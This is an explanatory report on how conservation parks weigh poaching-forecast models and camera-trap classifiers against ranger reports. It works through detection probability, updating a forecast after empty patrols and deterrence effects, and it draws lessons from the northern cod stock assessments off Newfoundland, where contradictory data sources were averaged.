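# Who decides when a predictive model and field observers disagree in conservation patrols

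## Patrol forecasts, ranger reports and the ways they disagree

Rangers patrol national parks and wildlife reserves to find and stop poaching. They have far more ground than they can cover, so someone has to choose where they go. Traditionally, that choice was based on what rangers and their managers knew of the land. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have also offered parks models that forecast where poachers are likely to strike. Other models sort the photographs that automatic cameras take of wildlife. Here, a *forecast* is a model's estimate of what is or will be present at a place, and an *observer* is a person who reports from the field or reviews images from it. Forecasts and observers often disagree, and a park then has to decide which to act on.

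### What a patrol does and records

According to *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019), rangers on patrol confiscate the traps they find, free live animals from snares (wire loops that tighten around a leg or neck) and arrest any poachers they meet. Rangers patrol on foot in the two Ugandan parks in the study, Murchison Falls and Queen Elizabeth. In Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia they ride motorbikes, which are faster but make it easier to miss a wire in the undergrowth. Srepok had 72 rangers for 4,300 square kilometres, or about 60 square kilometres each. *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020) reports that at one time only 60 rangers covered Murchison Falls, which is about as large.

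Patrols record much of what they learn in SMART, the Spatial Monitoring and Reporting Tool, free software that a partnership of nine conservation groups created in 2011. According to Mongabay's *Flagship conservation platforms SMART and EarthRanger join forces in new tech partnership* (2026), 1,200 sites in more than 100 countries now use it. Each entry includes a GPS location, the date and time, the patrol leader's name and the means of transport. Rangers enter the animals and people they saw, along with campsites, cut trees, firearms, bullet cartridges, snares and carcasses. This record is the *patrol report*, and it includes the places where rangers found nothing.

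Patrol records have gaps that a map of the routes doesn't show. Rangers in the parks that Xu and colleagues studied typically logged their position only once every 30 minutes. The researchers joined these points to reconstruct each route, then calculated *patrol effort*, the number of kilometres travelled in each part of the park. A slow, careful search and a quick walk along the same path count as the same effort, although the slow search is more likely to find a snare.

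In principle, rangers collect data, staff debrief them and analyse the results, and managers use the analysis to choose the next patrols. One ranger told WILDLABS, an online community for conservation technology, that after a SMART report for March 2015 showed threats at certain points in the park, rangers patrolled those points and arrested six people within two days. Many parks don't manage this regularly. *Assessing the Adaptive Management Process in SMART Sites* (Wyatt, Singh and Read, 2023) surveyed 49 sites in 14 Asian and African countries and found that only 39 per cent regularly produced patrol reports for use in planning. Planning scored lowest of the eight activities assessed, at 30 per cent. The sites reported on themselves, and the planning score may be somewhat low because some of the questions concerned an add-on that few sites use. Parks that rarely review their patrol reports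 are unlikely to notice when the reports contradict a forecast.

SMART mostly stores data after the fact. EarthRanger, another widely used platform, shows patrols and animals in real time, and the two are merging into one product, SERCA. Uganda's wildlife authority runs EarthRanger at Murchison Falls and Queen Elizabeth, where command centres gather live data from rangers' phones, according to Oxpeckers' *The tech inside Uganda's militarised conservation state*. Live data lets headquarters staff weigh in while a patrol is still out.

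### How a park becomes a forecast

To build a poaching model, researchers divide the park into a grid of cells, usually one kilometre on each side. Murchison Falls has 4,613 cells in Xu and colleagues' data. Researchers also divide time into three-month periods, which is roughly how often rangers draw up new patrol strategies. The basic unit of data is one cell in one period.

For each cell, the model uses features that change little: slope, forest cover, animal density, and the distance to rivers, roads, villages and patrol posts. It also uses how much rangers patrolled the cell in the previous period, because a recent patrol may have scared poachers off. The model learns from past finds, which Xu and colleagues reduce to whether or not rangers observed poaching in a given cell and period. Positive records made up only 14.3 per cent of the total in Murchison Falls and 0.36 per cent in Srepok,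 where six years of patrols yielded 155 out of 43,269. Older data help little because staffing, prices for illegal wildlife goods and the landscape all change, so the researchers trained each model on only three years of records.

The model produces a number for every cell, which software can draw as a heat map or group into high, medium and low. In this report, *risk score* means the number or category that users receive. Its meaning varies from model to model. For Xu and colleagues, it is the chance both that poachers strike a cell and that rangers find the evidence, given a stated amount of patrol effort. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Against Poaching*, separately estimate the chance that poaching is happening in each cell and month, and the chance that a patrol detects it if it is. A manager who reads the combined chance as the chance of poaching alone will underrate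 places where snares are hard to find.

The most studied system is PAWS, the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security, which the computer scientist Milind Tambe and colleagues introduced in 2014. Perrault and colleagues describe three modules. One predicts poaching, another uses game theory to spread patrols across the park, and a third turns the result into detailed routes that account for terrain. Rangers have tested its forecasts in Uganda and Cambodia, and a trial version is available with SMART 7. According to SMART, when the developers took a risk map to the Rio Bravo reserve in Belize, rangers already knew some of the high-risk areas well, and some lay off the trails. Kong and colleagues, whose model belongs to the same line of research, plan pilots in Murchison Falls and in Nigeria's Cross River National Park. If the results are conclusive, they plan to compare the model's guidance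 with rangers' intuition.

A similar problem arises in wildlife monitoring, where motion-activated cameras called camera traps can produce millions of pictures, many showing only moving grass. Classifiers, which are models that assign a label to each image, now do much of the sorting. *Rangers reimagine AI in wildlife monitoring* (Eco News, 2026) reports that Indigenous rangers in the Warddeken protected area in northern Australia used a classifier called MegaDetector to cut the images needing analysis from 925,088 to 172,290, and that processing time fell from six months to two. People there still help with verification.

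Ferguson's *AI cuts wildlife tracking time from months to days* describes a study by Washington State University and Google in which SpeciesNet, a classifier that identifies species, processed images from Washington State, Montana and Guatemala with no human review. Conclusions about where animals live and why matched those from expert labels in roughly 85 to 90 per cent of cases. The result is strong for mapping common species, where repeated observations make up for individual mistakes. It does little to resolve a disagreement over one photograph, and very rare or easily confused species remain a problem.

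### Four moments of disagreement

Before a patrol, a manager may doubt the map. For early 2017, the model of Xu and colleagues predicted low risk in several parts of Murchison Falls that rangers had patrolled heavily for years, including the north-west, and the researchers concluded that rangers should focus elsewhere. But a warden could conclude that poachers avoid the north-west because rangers keep patrolling it. The model includes the previous period's patrol effort to allow for this, but three months of effort may be a poor stand-in for years of steady presence, so the warden can't tell from the map alone which explanation is right.

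Rangers on patrol learn things that a forecast made weeks earlier could not include. Suppose a team heading to a high-risk cell crosses fresh footprints leading the other way. The forecast covers a square kilometre over three months, and the footprints may be an hour old. Following them seems sensible, but the diversion can leave the patrol data incomplete. Xu and colleagues note that rangers who respond to an emergency, such as hearing a poacher in the distance, may lose the chance to record snares or cartridges they have found. The database may then show that they crossed the cell and found nothing.

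When a patrol finds nothing, the result is often hard to interpret. In November and December 2017, rangers in Murchison Falls searched 18 cells from the high-risk group and found signs of poaching in six. Poachers may not have been in the other twelve, or the rangers may have missed well-hidden snares. Neither would necessarily make the forecast wrong, because "high" is relative. A cell in the top group can still be more likely than not to yield nothing on a given patrol.

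A person reviewing images may see an animal where the classifier has reported none. One cause is the confidence threshold, the score an identification must reach before the software accepts it. The Quoin's *Building an AI workflow for camera trap surveys*, an account of camera monitoring on a property in Tasmania, explains that a low threshold lets a brown rock be identified as a wallaby, while a high one leaves real animals unidentified. The classifier there gives bandicoots lower confidence scores than wombats or Tasmanian devils, so a threshold that suits devils may leave bandicoots for a human reviewer to spot.

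That reviewer can only object to images that reach a human. At Warddeken, more than 750,000 images were removed from the set to be analysed. If any of them contained an animal, nobody would discover the disagreement unless someone checked a sample.

### What is true, what to do, and who settles it

Disagreements between a person and a model raise three separate questions. The first is what is probably true, such as whether there are snares in this cell or an animal in this picture. The second is what the system *recommends*, whether that is a ranked map, a target area or a route. The third is who holds the *decision right*, the authority to settle what happens, regardless of who or what made the recommendation.

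The first two can come apart even inside the software. When planning patrols, Xu and colleagues give each cell a value U:

U = g − β × g × ν

Here g is the forecast chance of detecting poaching, ν is the model's uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1, and β is a setting, also between 0 and 1, for how strongly the planner wants to avoid uncertain cells. Suppose cell A has a forecast of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.8, while cell B has a forecast of 0.4 and an uncertainty of 0.1. With β at 0, A has the higher score, 0.5 to 0.4, so the patrol goes to A. With β at 1, A's score falls to 0.10 and B's to 0.36, so the patrol goes to B. The recommendation changed because someone chose a different attitude to risk, not because the forecasts changed. A ranger could therefore prefer A without disputing any of the model's numbers.

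Image classifiers involve a similar choice. Ammar, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence and decision support in applied ecology* that false alarms and missed detections have unequal consequences. They advise setting performance thresholds in advance, ideally with the people who will use the results. Improving a classifier's accuracy does not determine how much worse it is to miss a poacher than to make a wasted trip.

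Who has the right to decide depends on how the park organises itself. Microsoft's one-page diagram, *Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS)*, leaves the decision with the rangers, who can use the routes the system generates or work out their own from the heat map. In an opinion piece in The Indian Express, *How AI can transform tiger conservation and wildlife protection*, the secretary general of the Global Tiger Forum argues that AI should assist forest guards and field directors because no algorithm can replace their instinct or wisdom. This is a view about who should decide, and the piece does not compare the guards' instinct with a model's forecasts, so a guard's instinct could still be the worse forecast on any given day.

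A person can also accept a forecast and still reject the recommendation. Many of Srepok's rivers are impossible to cross in the wet season. The system might recommend an August patrol to a high-risk cell on the far bank of one. The manager may agree that the cell is full of snares but send the team somewhere else, because the rangers can't get there or might drown trying. This is an *override*, a choice to act against the system's recommendation. Something similar happened in Srepok when illegal logging surged in a nearby park and rangers left the sanctuary to provide backup, because the need there was greater regardless of the sanctuary's risk map.

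Conversely, a warden may distrust the forecast for a remote, rarely patrolled area and send a team there anyway, because the model has so little data on it. Xu and colleagues suggest such patrols to reduce the bias in the records.

These differences matter when a park later tries to work out whether its people or its model did better. If the records show only that a patrol did not go where the system proposed, the park cannot tell whether a flooded river blocked the way or a warden thought the map was wrong, and only the warden's doubt is evidence about where the snares are.

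## How far a patrol report should change a forecast

A warden who doubts a forecast can send a patrol to check it. If the rangers find a fresh snare, someone has been poaching in that cell, which largely settles the disagreement. If they find nothing, there may still be poaching, because they may have walked past the snares. Xu and colleagues call this one-sided noise. A find is reliable however short the patrol was, but an empty report is more reliable when the rangers covered more ground. How far an empty report should lower the forecast depends on the *detection probability*, the chance that a patrol finds signs of poaching when they are there.

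### What an empty visit is worth

Suppose a model gives each of 100 cells a 0.6 chance of containing snares, and the forecast is accurate, so 60 cells have snares and 40 don't. Rangers visit every cell once, with a 0.3 chance of finding snares in a cell that has them. They find snares in 18 of the 60 cells and miss them in the other 42. They also find nothing in the 40 cells without snares. Of these 82 empty reports, 42 come from cells with snares, so an empty report lowers the chance that a cell has snares from 0.6 to 42/82, or about 0.51.

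The same reasoning works for any number of visits. Call the forecast r, the detection probability p and the number of empty visits n. The chance that a cell has snares and that every visit misses them is r(1 − p)^n. The chance that it has none is 1 − r, and in that case every visit comes back empty. Dividing the first chance by the sum of the two gives the updated forecast:

P(snares | n empty visits) = r(1 − p)^n / [(1 − r) + r(1 − p)^n]

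If the forecast r is 0.6 and each visit has a chance p of 0.3 of finding snares that are present, five empty visits lower the forecast to 0.20, and it takes ten to get it below 0.05. The rule is simple enough to use at a patrol post when stated in odds, because each empty visit multiplies the odds of snares by 1 − p. A forecast of 0.6 means odds of 1.5 to 1, and one empty visit cuts them to 1.05 to 1, slightly better than even.

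A manager might prefer to split the difference, counting the forecast as 0.6 and "nothing found" as 0. The average is 0.30, which is much too low after one visit and too high after five. It comes out the same in both cases because it takes no account of how many visits there were or how thorough they were. Averaging again after each visit doesn't help, since five rounds would take the forecast down to 0.02. (Averaging can go wrong in a different way when one of the two sources is wrong as a whole.)

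Missed snares alone could account for the 12 empty searches in Murchison Falls in late 2017. If all 18 high-risk cells had held snares and each search had a 0.3 chance of finding them, rangers would have expected to find snares in five or six cells, and they found them in six. A mediocre forecast with better detection could have produced the same count, so the count alone can't show how good the forecast was.

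The formula requires the chance of poaching alone, not a score like Xu and colleagues', which combines it with the chance that a patrol detects the poaching. If the planned patrol would find snares 30 per cent of the time when they are present, a score of 0.18 corresponds to a 0.6 chance that snares are there. Using 0.18 in the formula would give 0.13 after one empty visit, when the right answer is 0.51.

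### How often patrols miss snares

The figure of 0.3 is only an example, but field experiments suggest that it is realistic and perhaps too high. In *Experimental estimation of snare detectability for robust threat monitoring* (O'Kelly, Rowcliffe and colleagues, 2018), seven teams set harmless string snares in 22 one-kilometre squares of Cambodian forest. Two other teams then searched each square, each walking about two kilometres, slightly more than the average patrol effort of 1.75 kilometres per cell in the Murchison Falls data. The first search found 18 per cent of the 115 snares and snare lines, and the second found 22 per cent.

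In a larger experiment in the same sanctuary, Ibbett, Milner-Gulland and Beale (2020, *Experimentally assessing the effect of search effort on snare detectability*) varied how long teams searched for 886 dummy snares, which local guides had placed where a hunter might. In a plot of a quarter of a square kilometre, a team had about an 8 per cent chance of finding a given snare in 15 minutes, 20 per cent in an hour and 30 per cent in an hour and a half. After three searches of every plot, the teams had found only 42 per cent of the snares.

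These percentages are for a single snare, whereas p in the formula is for a whole cell. If a patrol has a 20 per cent chance of finding each snare separately, it has a 36 per cent chance of finding at least one of two and a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one of five. A report of no snares is therefore stronger evidence against heavy snaring than against a single snare.

Repeat visits also provide less evidence than the formula implies, because it assumes that every visit has the same, independent chance of success. In the experiment by O'Kelly and colleagues, the two teams found 11 snares in common. If the searches had been independent and every snare equally hard to find, they would have had about five in common. Ibbett and colleagues saw the same pattern. Teams found 17 per cent of snares that nobody had found before, but 33 per cent of those that one earlier team had found, perhaps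 because earlier searchers had left footprints and cut branches. Some snares may also be easier to see. Either way, any snares that remain after several empty visits are likely to be hard to find, so the fifth empty visit should lower the forecast less than the first.

What a patrol finds also depends on who searches. Three people made more than 40 per cent of the finds in the experiment by Ibbett and colleagues, and searchers judged their colleagues' ability more accurately than their own. O'Kelly and colleagues found no significant difference between whole teams, though their sample was small. A warden who knows which rangers search well has reason to treat their empty reports as stronger evidence. The patrol leader's opinion of the search is probably not the best guide.

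A park doesn't know how many snares its patrols have missed, so it has to estimate p, usually from repeat visits. O'Kelly and colleagues tried two standard statistical models on their counts and could check the answers, since they knew how many snares were out there. The true detection probability was 0.20. One model put it at 0.28 and the other at 0.48. The data set was small and the researchers describe the exercise as exploratory, but errors of that size have large effects on a forecast that starts at 0.6:

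| Empty visits | p = 0.20 | p = 0.30 | p = 0.48 | Forecast averaged once with zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.04 | below 0.01 | 0.30 |

After five empty visits, a park that believes the estimate of 0.48 would treat the cell as almost certainly free of snares. If the true figure is 0.20, a third of such cells still have snares.

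### When a reported find may be wrong

So far, this report has treated a find as proof of poaching. Poaching models generally do the same, and Kong and colleagues explicitly assume that rangers never report poaching where there is none. That is reasonable when a ranger finds a new wire snare. But rangers also record cartridges and carcasses, and a team may mistake a lion's kill for a poacher's. A rusted snare from two years ago is evidence of poaching, but not of poaching in the quarter the forecast covers.

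Suppose a patrol in a cell with no current poaching has a 2 per cent chance of mistaking an old or harmless sign for current poaching. Of 1,000 cells with a forecast of 0.05, 50 would have snares and 950 would not. With a detection probability of 0.3, patrols would correctly report poaching in 15 of the 50. They would also report it by mistake in 19 of the 950. Only 15 of the 34 reports would be right, so a report of poaching should raise a cell's forecast from 0.05 to 0.44, not to 1.

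The same report from cells with a forecast of 0.6 would be right 96 per cent of the time, because fewer of those cells are free of poaching and so there are fewer chances for a false report. A small error rate therefore matters most where poaching signs are rare, as in Srepok. The surprising find still raises the forecast almost ninefold, which is a strong argument for sending another patrol. If that patrol independently reports poaching as well, the forecast rises to 0.92. But if the second team only looks at the same rusted wire and makes the same mistake, its report adds nothing. A photograph showing the condition of the wire may be more useful than a second observer.

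### Building missed snares into the model

Missed detections can distort a forecast before anyone disputes it, because the model is trained on patrol reports. A model that doesn't allow for missed detections treats every cell with an empty report as free of illegal activity, even if the rangers crossed only one corner of it.

*Adversary models account for imperfect crime data* (Gholami, Mc Carthy and colleagues, 2018) deals with this by leaving the least reliable records out of some of the training data. Its method, iWare-E, trains a group of simple models, each on a different version of the same data. The first version includes every record. The second leaves out empty records from cells where rangers walked half a kilometre or less, the third raises the cut-off to one kilometre, and so on up to 7.5 kilometres. Every version keeps all the finds, however short the patrol. The forecast for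 each cell combines only the models whose cut-off is no higher than the patrol effort there.

If rangers walk 400 metres through one cell and six kilometres through another and find nothing in either, the first model treats both cells as clean. All the others discard the short walk, but most still learn from the long one.

Xu and colleagues later refined the method, choosing cut-offs that leave each model a similar amount of data and setting the votes' weights by how well they predict. They measured its effect with AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen record with a find above a randomly chosen record without one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Across their data from Uganda and Cambodia, iWare-E raised AUC by 0.100 on average. For decision trees in Murchison Falls, AUC rose from 0.599 to 0.699.

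Discarding records is crude, since each simple model either trusts an empty report completely or ignores it. WildFlow, the model that Kong and colleagues developed, keeps the short patrols and estimates what each is worth. One part of it estimates r, the chance of poaching in each cell and month, from the landscape, the weather and the previous month's patrol effort. A second part, the detection head, estimates p for each visit from the terrain and the distance that rangers walked. Training adjusts both until the actual patrol records are as probable as the model can make them. For a cell where two visits found nothing, that probability is

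(1 − r) + r(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

This is the denominator of the updating formula, with a separate p for each visit.

Repeated visits help the model estimate r and p separately. The model treats a cell as either poached or not for the whole month, so if one patrol finds a snare and two others that month find nothing, it counts those two as misses. But rangers remove the snares they find, so a later patrol may find nothing because an earlier one had already removed them. The model could then overestimate how often rangers miss snares.

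To estimate r, WildFlow uses flow matching, a technique from generative AI. It starts with the risk map from a simple linear model, adds random noise, and learns to shift the values step by step towards a better map. At each step, a neural network passes information between neighbouring cells. Nobody has a true map of poaching to use as a training target, so the researchers first infer one from patrol records.

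They tested WildFlow against six other models, giving all of them a detection head so that only the estimate of r differed. The measure was AUPR, which is high when a model puts the cells with finds near the top of its list and raises few false alarms. A perfect model scores 1. These are the averages over the test years, with the best rivals and two cut-down versions of WildFlow:

| Model | Murchison Falls, 2017–2021 | Queen Elizabeth, 2014–2016 |
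|---|---|---|
| WildFlow | 0.411 | 0.205 |
| Graph neural network | 0.384 | 0.162 |
| Logistic regression | 0.367 | 0.186 |
| WildFlow without the linear starting map | 0.37 | not tested |
| WildFlow without the detection head | 0.30 | not tested |

WildFlow outperformed the best competing model by 7.0 per cent in Murchison Falls and 10.2 per cent in Queen Elizabeth, but not in every year. In Murchison Falls in 2019, the graph neural network, which also shares information between neighbouring cells, scored 0.526 to WildFlow's 0.409.

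Logistic regression, a basic statistical method, was the best alternative to WildFlow in Queen Elizabeth and beat several neural networks in both parks. Kong and colleagues attribute this to more complex models overfitting the small, noisy data sets. In Murchison Falls, replacing WildFlow's elaborate estimate of r with logistic regression lowered its score by 0.044, while removing the detection head lowered it by about 0.11. A park with a limited budget would probably gain more from a simple model that allows for missed snares than from a complex one that doesn't.

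That conclusion needs some care because the researchers could score the models only on what rangers found, since nobody knows where the undiscovered snares were. The detection head uses the distance that rangers walked in the test month, and longer patrols find more. Some of the drop may therefore come from worse predictions of where rangers would find snares rather than of where poachers were. The tests also covered groups of cells around those with the most recorded poaching, so they provide little evidence about remote, thinly patrolled areas, where missed snares are the biggest problem and where the researchers plan to run their blind tests.

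### When patrols drive poachers away

A patrol that finds nothing may also mean that poachers were there when the model made its forecast and have since left because of the rangers. Researchers call this deterrence if the poachers stop poaching, and displacement if they move elsewhere.

Deterrence is hard to see in patrol data. If rangers walk ten kilometres in a cell in May and two in June, they will probably find fewer snares in June even if the poachers have changed nothing. Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2020), in *Game Theory on the Ground*, criticise earlier studies for not accounting for this. They used records from Murchison Falls and Queen Elizabeth from 2010 to 2016 and modelled the chance of a find from how attractive the cell is to poachers and how much rangers patrolled it in the current and previous periods.

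More past patrol effort was associated with fewer finds over every timescale tested. In Queen Elizabeth, a typical increase of 1.6 kilometres of patrolling in a cell in the current quarter roughly doubles the odds of a find, but a typical increase of 1.4 kilometres in the previous quarter lowers them by about 7 per cent. A typical increase in one year's effort lowers the odds the next year by about 26 per cent. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security*, a follow-up on Queen Elizabeth alone, Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2021) report that these effects are statistically significant.

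The results for Murchison Falls are harder to rely on. Several of the park's coefficients match those for Queen Elizabeth almost to the third decimal place, which is unlikely to happen by chance in two different parks. Until someone explains the match, it is safer to treat the evidence as coming from Queen Elizabeth only.

Only 111 of 89,491 patrol observations in Queen Elizabeth were direct encounters with poachers. Because poachers so rarely see rangers, Xu and colleagues suspected that they react mainly to finding their snares gone. Consistent with this, past finds had a stronger effect than past effort over most timescales, though not from one month to the next. But this could be partly because rangers can't find a snare in April if they removed it in March, whatever the poacher decides to do. Ibbett and colleagues, writing at about the same time, concluded that little was known about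 whether removing snares deters hunters.

In Queen Elizabeth, the evidence for displacement is that a cell tended to have more poaching after a period with more finds in neighbouring cells. But poaching is clustered, so nearby finds could reflect a busy area rather than poachers moving. The 2021 follow-up provides better evidence because it found the same pattern using patrol effort in neighbouring cells instead of finds. It still doesn't rule out that rangers had increased patrols nearby because they had heard that poachers were coming.

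If patrols drive poachers away, the chance that there are snares in the cell now should fall faster after empty patrol reports than the formula suggests. Suppose each patrol has a one-in-five chance of making poachers remove all their snares and leave before the next visit. With a starting forecast of 0.6 and a detection probability of 0.3, the chance of snares after two empty visits is then 0.33, compared with 0.42 without deterrence.

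The other judgement is whether the forecast was wrong, and deterrence has the opposite implication here. A model may correctly rate a cell as high risk in January, and heavy patrols in February may drive poachers out by March. If the park treats the empty March patrol as a model error and moves its rangers elsewhere, the poachers can come back. The warden who thinks that north-west Murchison Falls is quiet only because rangers are always there is worried about this. The Queen Elizabeth figures make that plausible, but they don't show how long a patrol's effect lasts. A year of extra effort had only a slight effect on finds in the following three months, even though the year-on-year effect was the largest of all.

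## Why averaging two contradictory signals can fail

Adjusting a forecast for the detection probability allows for patrols that miss some of what is there, but it still assumes that both sources basically work, and sometimes one doesn't. Rangers may have copied a coordinate wrongly and searched the next valley, or the model may have been trained on records that no longer describe the park. The two sources can then differ by more than ordinary error would explain, and a number halfway between them may be a worse guess than either.

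Fisheries scientists faced this problem long before parks had poaching models. They estimate the size of a fish stock, a population managed as a unit, from several indirect sources that often disagree, and they traditionally took a weighted average. Schnute and Hilborn (1993) showed in *Analysis of Contradictory Data Sources in Fish Stock Assessment* that when scientists allow for the possibility that a model or data source is wrong, the most likely value lies at one of the conflicting estimates rather than between them.

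### Writing off one reading or two

Suppose two sources estimate the number of antelope in a reserve. One gives 100 and the other 500, each with a standard error of 50, so a sound source would be within 50 of the true number about two times in three. The conventional method weights each estimate by its precision. Here the precisions are equal, so the combined estimate is 300, with a standard error of 35 and a 95 per cent range of 231 to 369. That range excludes both original estimates, yet it is narrower than the range from either source alone. The formula for the standard error does not depend on how far apart the two estimates are.

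To see where 300 comes from, call the true number θ and the readings x₁ and x₂. The likelihood of θ measures how probable the readings would be if θ were the truth. The conventional version multiplies two bell curves:

L(θ) = N(x₁; θ, σ) × N(x₂; θ, σ)

N(x; θ, σ) is the height at x of a bell curve centred on θ with standard error σ. If the true value is 300, both readings are four standard errors away, which is very unlikely. If the true value is 100, one reading is exactly right and the other is eight standard errors away, which is far less likely. By this calculation, 300 is about nine million times as likely as 100.

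Now suppose that each source has a 20 per cent chance of being worthless, in which case its reading could be anything from 0 to 1,000, whatever the truth. Calling that chance w, a simple version of the either-or likelihood is:

L(θ) = [(1 − w) N(x₁; θ, σ) + w/1000] × [(1 − w) N(x₂; θ, σ) + w/1000]

Each bracket adds up two possible explanations for a reading. The source either worked and gave a number close to the true value, or failed and could have given any number.

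| True value | Bracket for the reading of 100 | Bracket for the reading of 500 | Likelihood (× 10⁻⁸) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0066 | 0.0002 | 132 |
| 300 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 4.1 |
| 500 | 0.0002 | 0.0066 | 132 |

Either reading is now about 32 times as likely as 300, because a true value of 300 would almost certainly mean that both sources had failed, whereas a true value of 100 requires only one failure.

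More reliable sources make the midpoint look worse, so this result doesn't depend on a gloomy view of them. If each has only a 5 per cent chance of being worthless, either reading is about 138 times as likely as 300, because both sources failing is now much less likely than just one failing. The midpoint becomes the best guess again only when the chance of failure drops below about one in a million, which few people who have worked with field data would claim for any source.

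The likelihoods also give probabilities if every number from 0 to 1,000 seemed equally plausible beforehand. The chance that the truth is within 50 of 300 is then about 1 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for within 50 of 100 and 32 per cent for within 50 of 500. There is also an 11 per cent chance that both sources are worthless. Schnute and Hilborn likewise found that their method showed more uncertainty than the conventional one, which seems right when two sources contradict each other.

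The example doesn't show which reading to believe. It treats the two sources identically, so both readings are almost equally likely to be sound. More arithmetic on the same two numbers won't break this near-tie, but a third observation can. Suppose a new count, with the same 20 per cent chance of being worthless, gives 480. The chance that the reading of 500 is sound rises from 45 to 91 per cent, and the chance for the reading of 100 falls from 44 to 4 per cent. A plain average of all three would be 360, still far from any of the readings.

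The new count helps this much only if it can't be wrong for the same reason as the others, as a second look at the same rusted wire could be.

### Survey ships and trawlers off Newfoundland

Schnute and Hilborn's example was the northern cod, which lives off Newfoundland and Labrador and once supported the largest cod fishery in the world. Canadian scientists had two main indicators of the stock's size, which diverged during the 1980s. One came from research ships that towed nets across the area each autumn, and the other was the catch per hour of fishing that offshore trawlers reported.

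In early 1989, Baird and Bishop calibrated their population model separately to each source (*Assessment of the cod stock in NAFO Divisions 2J and 3KL*). The main output was fishing mortality, the rate at which boats remove fish. The target was 0.20, or 18 per cent of the harvestable stock each year according to Hutchings, Walters and Haedrich (*Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?*). The shares below use the same conversion.

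| Basis of the estimate | Fishing mortality, 1988 | Share caught in a year | Trend in the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research survey | 0.57 | 43% | Numbers falling since 1985 |
| Trawler catch rates | 0.30 | 26% | Numbers rising from 1978 to 1988 |
| Average of the two | 0.436 | 35% | Weight falling since 1984, to about 1 million tonnes |

One source indicated that the stock was shrinking, the other that it was growing. Baird and Bishop averaged the two mortality rates and based their advice on the result. In 1991, Baird, Bishop and Murphy wrote in *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels* that assessments had usually settled on a stock size midway between the two indicators, although nothing justified giving either more weight.

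George Winters, who headed another division of the same government department, objected to this in a 1986 memo that Hutchings and colleagues quote at length. He complained that the assessors had placed the truth at "some intermediate (and arbitrary) point" without seriously considering that both indicators might be wrong in the same direction, or that only one was wrong and should be dropped. Schnute and Hilborn used much the same reasoning seven years later.

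Winters was right that the assessors should not have assumed a midpoint, but his recalculated catch-rate index was also wrong. It showed a decline from 1983 to 1985, but Murphy and Shelton (1997), in *Commercial Catch Rate Data as an Index of Cod Abundance*, point out that later estimates show the stock growing until 1985.

Murphy and Shelton add that the assessors averaged separate results only in 1984, 1986, 1987 and 1989. In 1988, and again from 1990, they fitted both sources in one calibration to find the single stock history that came closest to all the data. Joint calibration is still a compromise, and the amount of data from each source can decide where it falls. The calibration by Baird, Bishop and Brodie (1990), in *The assessment of the cod stock in NAFO Divisions*, used 148 data points, 120 of them from the survey because it covered more ages and years. It produced estimates of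 about 850,000 tonnes for the stock at the start of 1989 and 0.56 for fishing mortality that year, which was close to what the survey alone had given for the year before. The survey may well have deserved that much influence, but having more data points was a poor reason to give it.

Francis (2017), in *Revisiting data weighting in fisheries stock assessment models*, uses the cod data as a famous example of conflict. When no model can fit both series well, at least one series must be wrong. Francis recommends fitting a separate model to each series and showing decision makers both models. A joint model that fits neither series hides the disagreement from them.

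### Why the trawlers kept catching fish

Francis suspects that the cod data were fine and that the mistake was assuming both series rose and fell in proportion to the stock. A catch rate measures the density of fish where the boats go. Suppose cod fill 100 squares of sea at 10 tonnes a square, then only 30 at the same density. The stock has fallen by 70 per cent, but a skipper who can find those 30 squares catches as much per hour as before. Murphy and Shelton report that something like this happened between 1989 and 1992, when trawlers kept up high catch rates on dense groups of cod in a small area. A patrol that always returns to the same productive valley could give the same false impression of poaching.

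Fleets also become more efficient. Catch rates more than tripled from 1978 to 1985, and Baird and colleagues came to believe that growing efficiency explained part of the increase. Murphy and Shelton disagree, because catch rates tracked their later estimates of the stock fairly well until about 1984. They think the serious problem was in the last years before the collapse.

The survey produced the worst single reading of the decade in 1986, when it suddenly showed far more cod than before. This error was the only reason the survey and the trawlers agreed in 1987. Scientists had some reason to accept the increase, since unusually cold water might have made the 1984 and 1985 surveys too low. The next assessment put the stock at about 1.5 million tonnes, and Baird and Bishop (1987), in *Assessment of the cod stock in NAFO divisions 2J+3KL*, calculated a target catch of 293,000 tonnes for 1988.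 Later work cut the estimate of the 1986 stock by about 40 per cent. Hutchings and colleagues argue that the jump should have aroused suspicion immediately, because cod could not have multiplied that fast in one year.

### What the inshore fishers saw

A third group, people who fished for cod from small boats near the coast, reported poor catches in the mid-1980s and blamed the offshore trawlers. *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery 1992), a briefing for Canada's parliament, shows inshore catches falling from 113,000 tonnes in 1982 to 72,000 in 1986. An inshore fishing association paid for a review by researchers at Memorial University, who concluded that the government was overestimating the stock. Officials dismissed the review as superficial, but according to Hutchings and colleagues, the government's own advisory committee had reached the same conclusion from the same data at about the same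 time.

Murphy and Shelton think it is misleading to tell this as a story of fishers who knew better than scientists, as people often do. They attribute the poor inshore catches to the small numbers of cod born in 1976 and 1977, and say the whole stock was still growing in the early 1980s. Inshore catches did recover as larger generations grew up, reaching 113,000 tonnes again in 1990. The fishers were right that cod were scarce where they fished, and their allies were right that the official estimates were too high, but scarcity near the coast didn't show that the whole stock was shrinking.

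Good inshore data might have served as the third observation. A scientist later told a parliamentary committee, according to openparliament.ca, that before the fishery closed, catch rates had come only from large vessels working far from the coast. The assessors tried to build an inshore index from the slips that fish plants filled in when they bought a catch, but gave up on them after 1988 because the slips rarely recorded how long anyone had fished. The inshore fishers' complaints therefore influenced the public argument more than they influenced the calculations.

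### How much the catch rates were to blame

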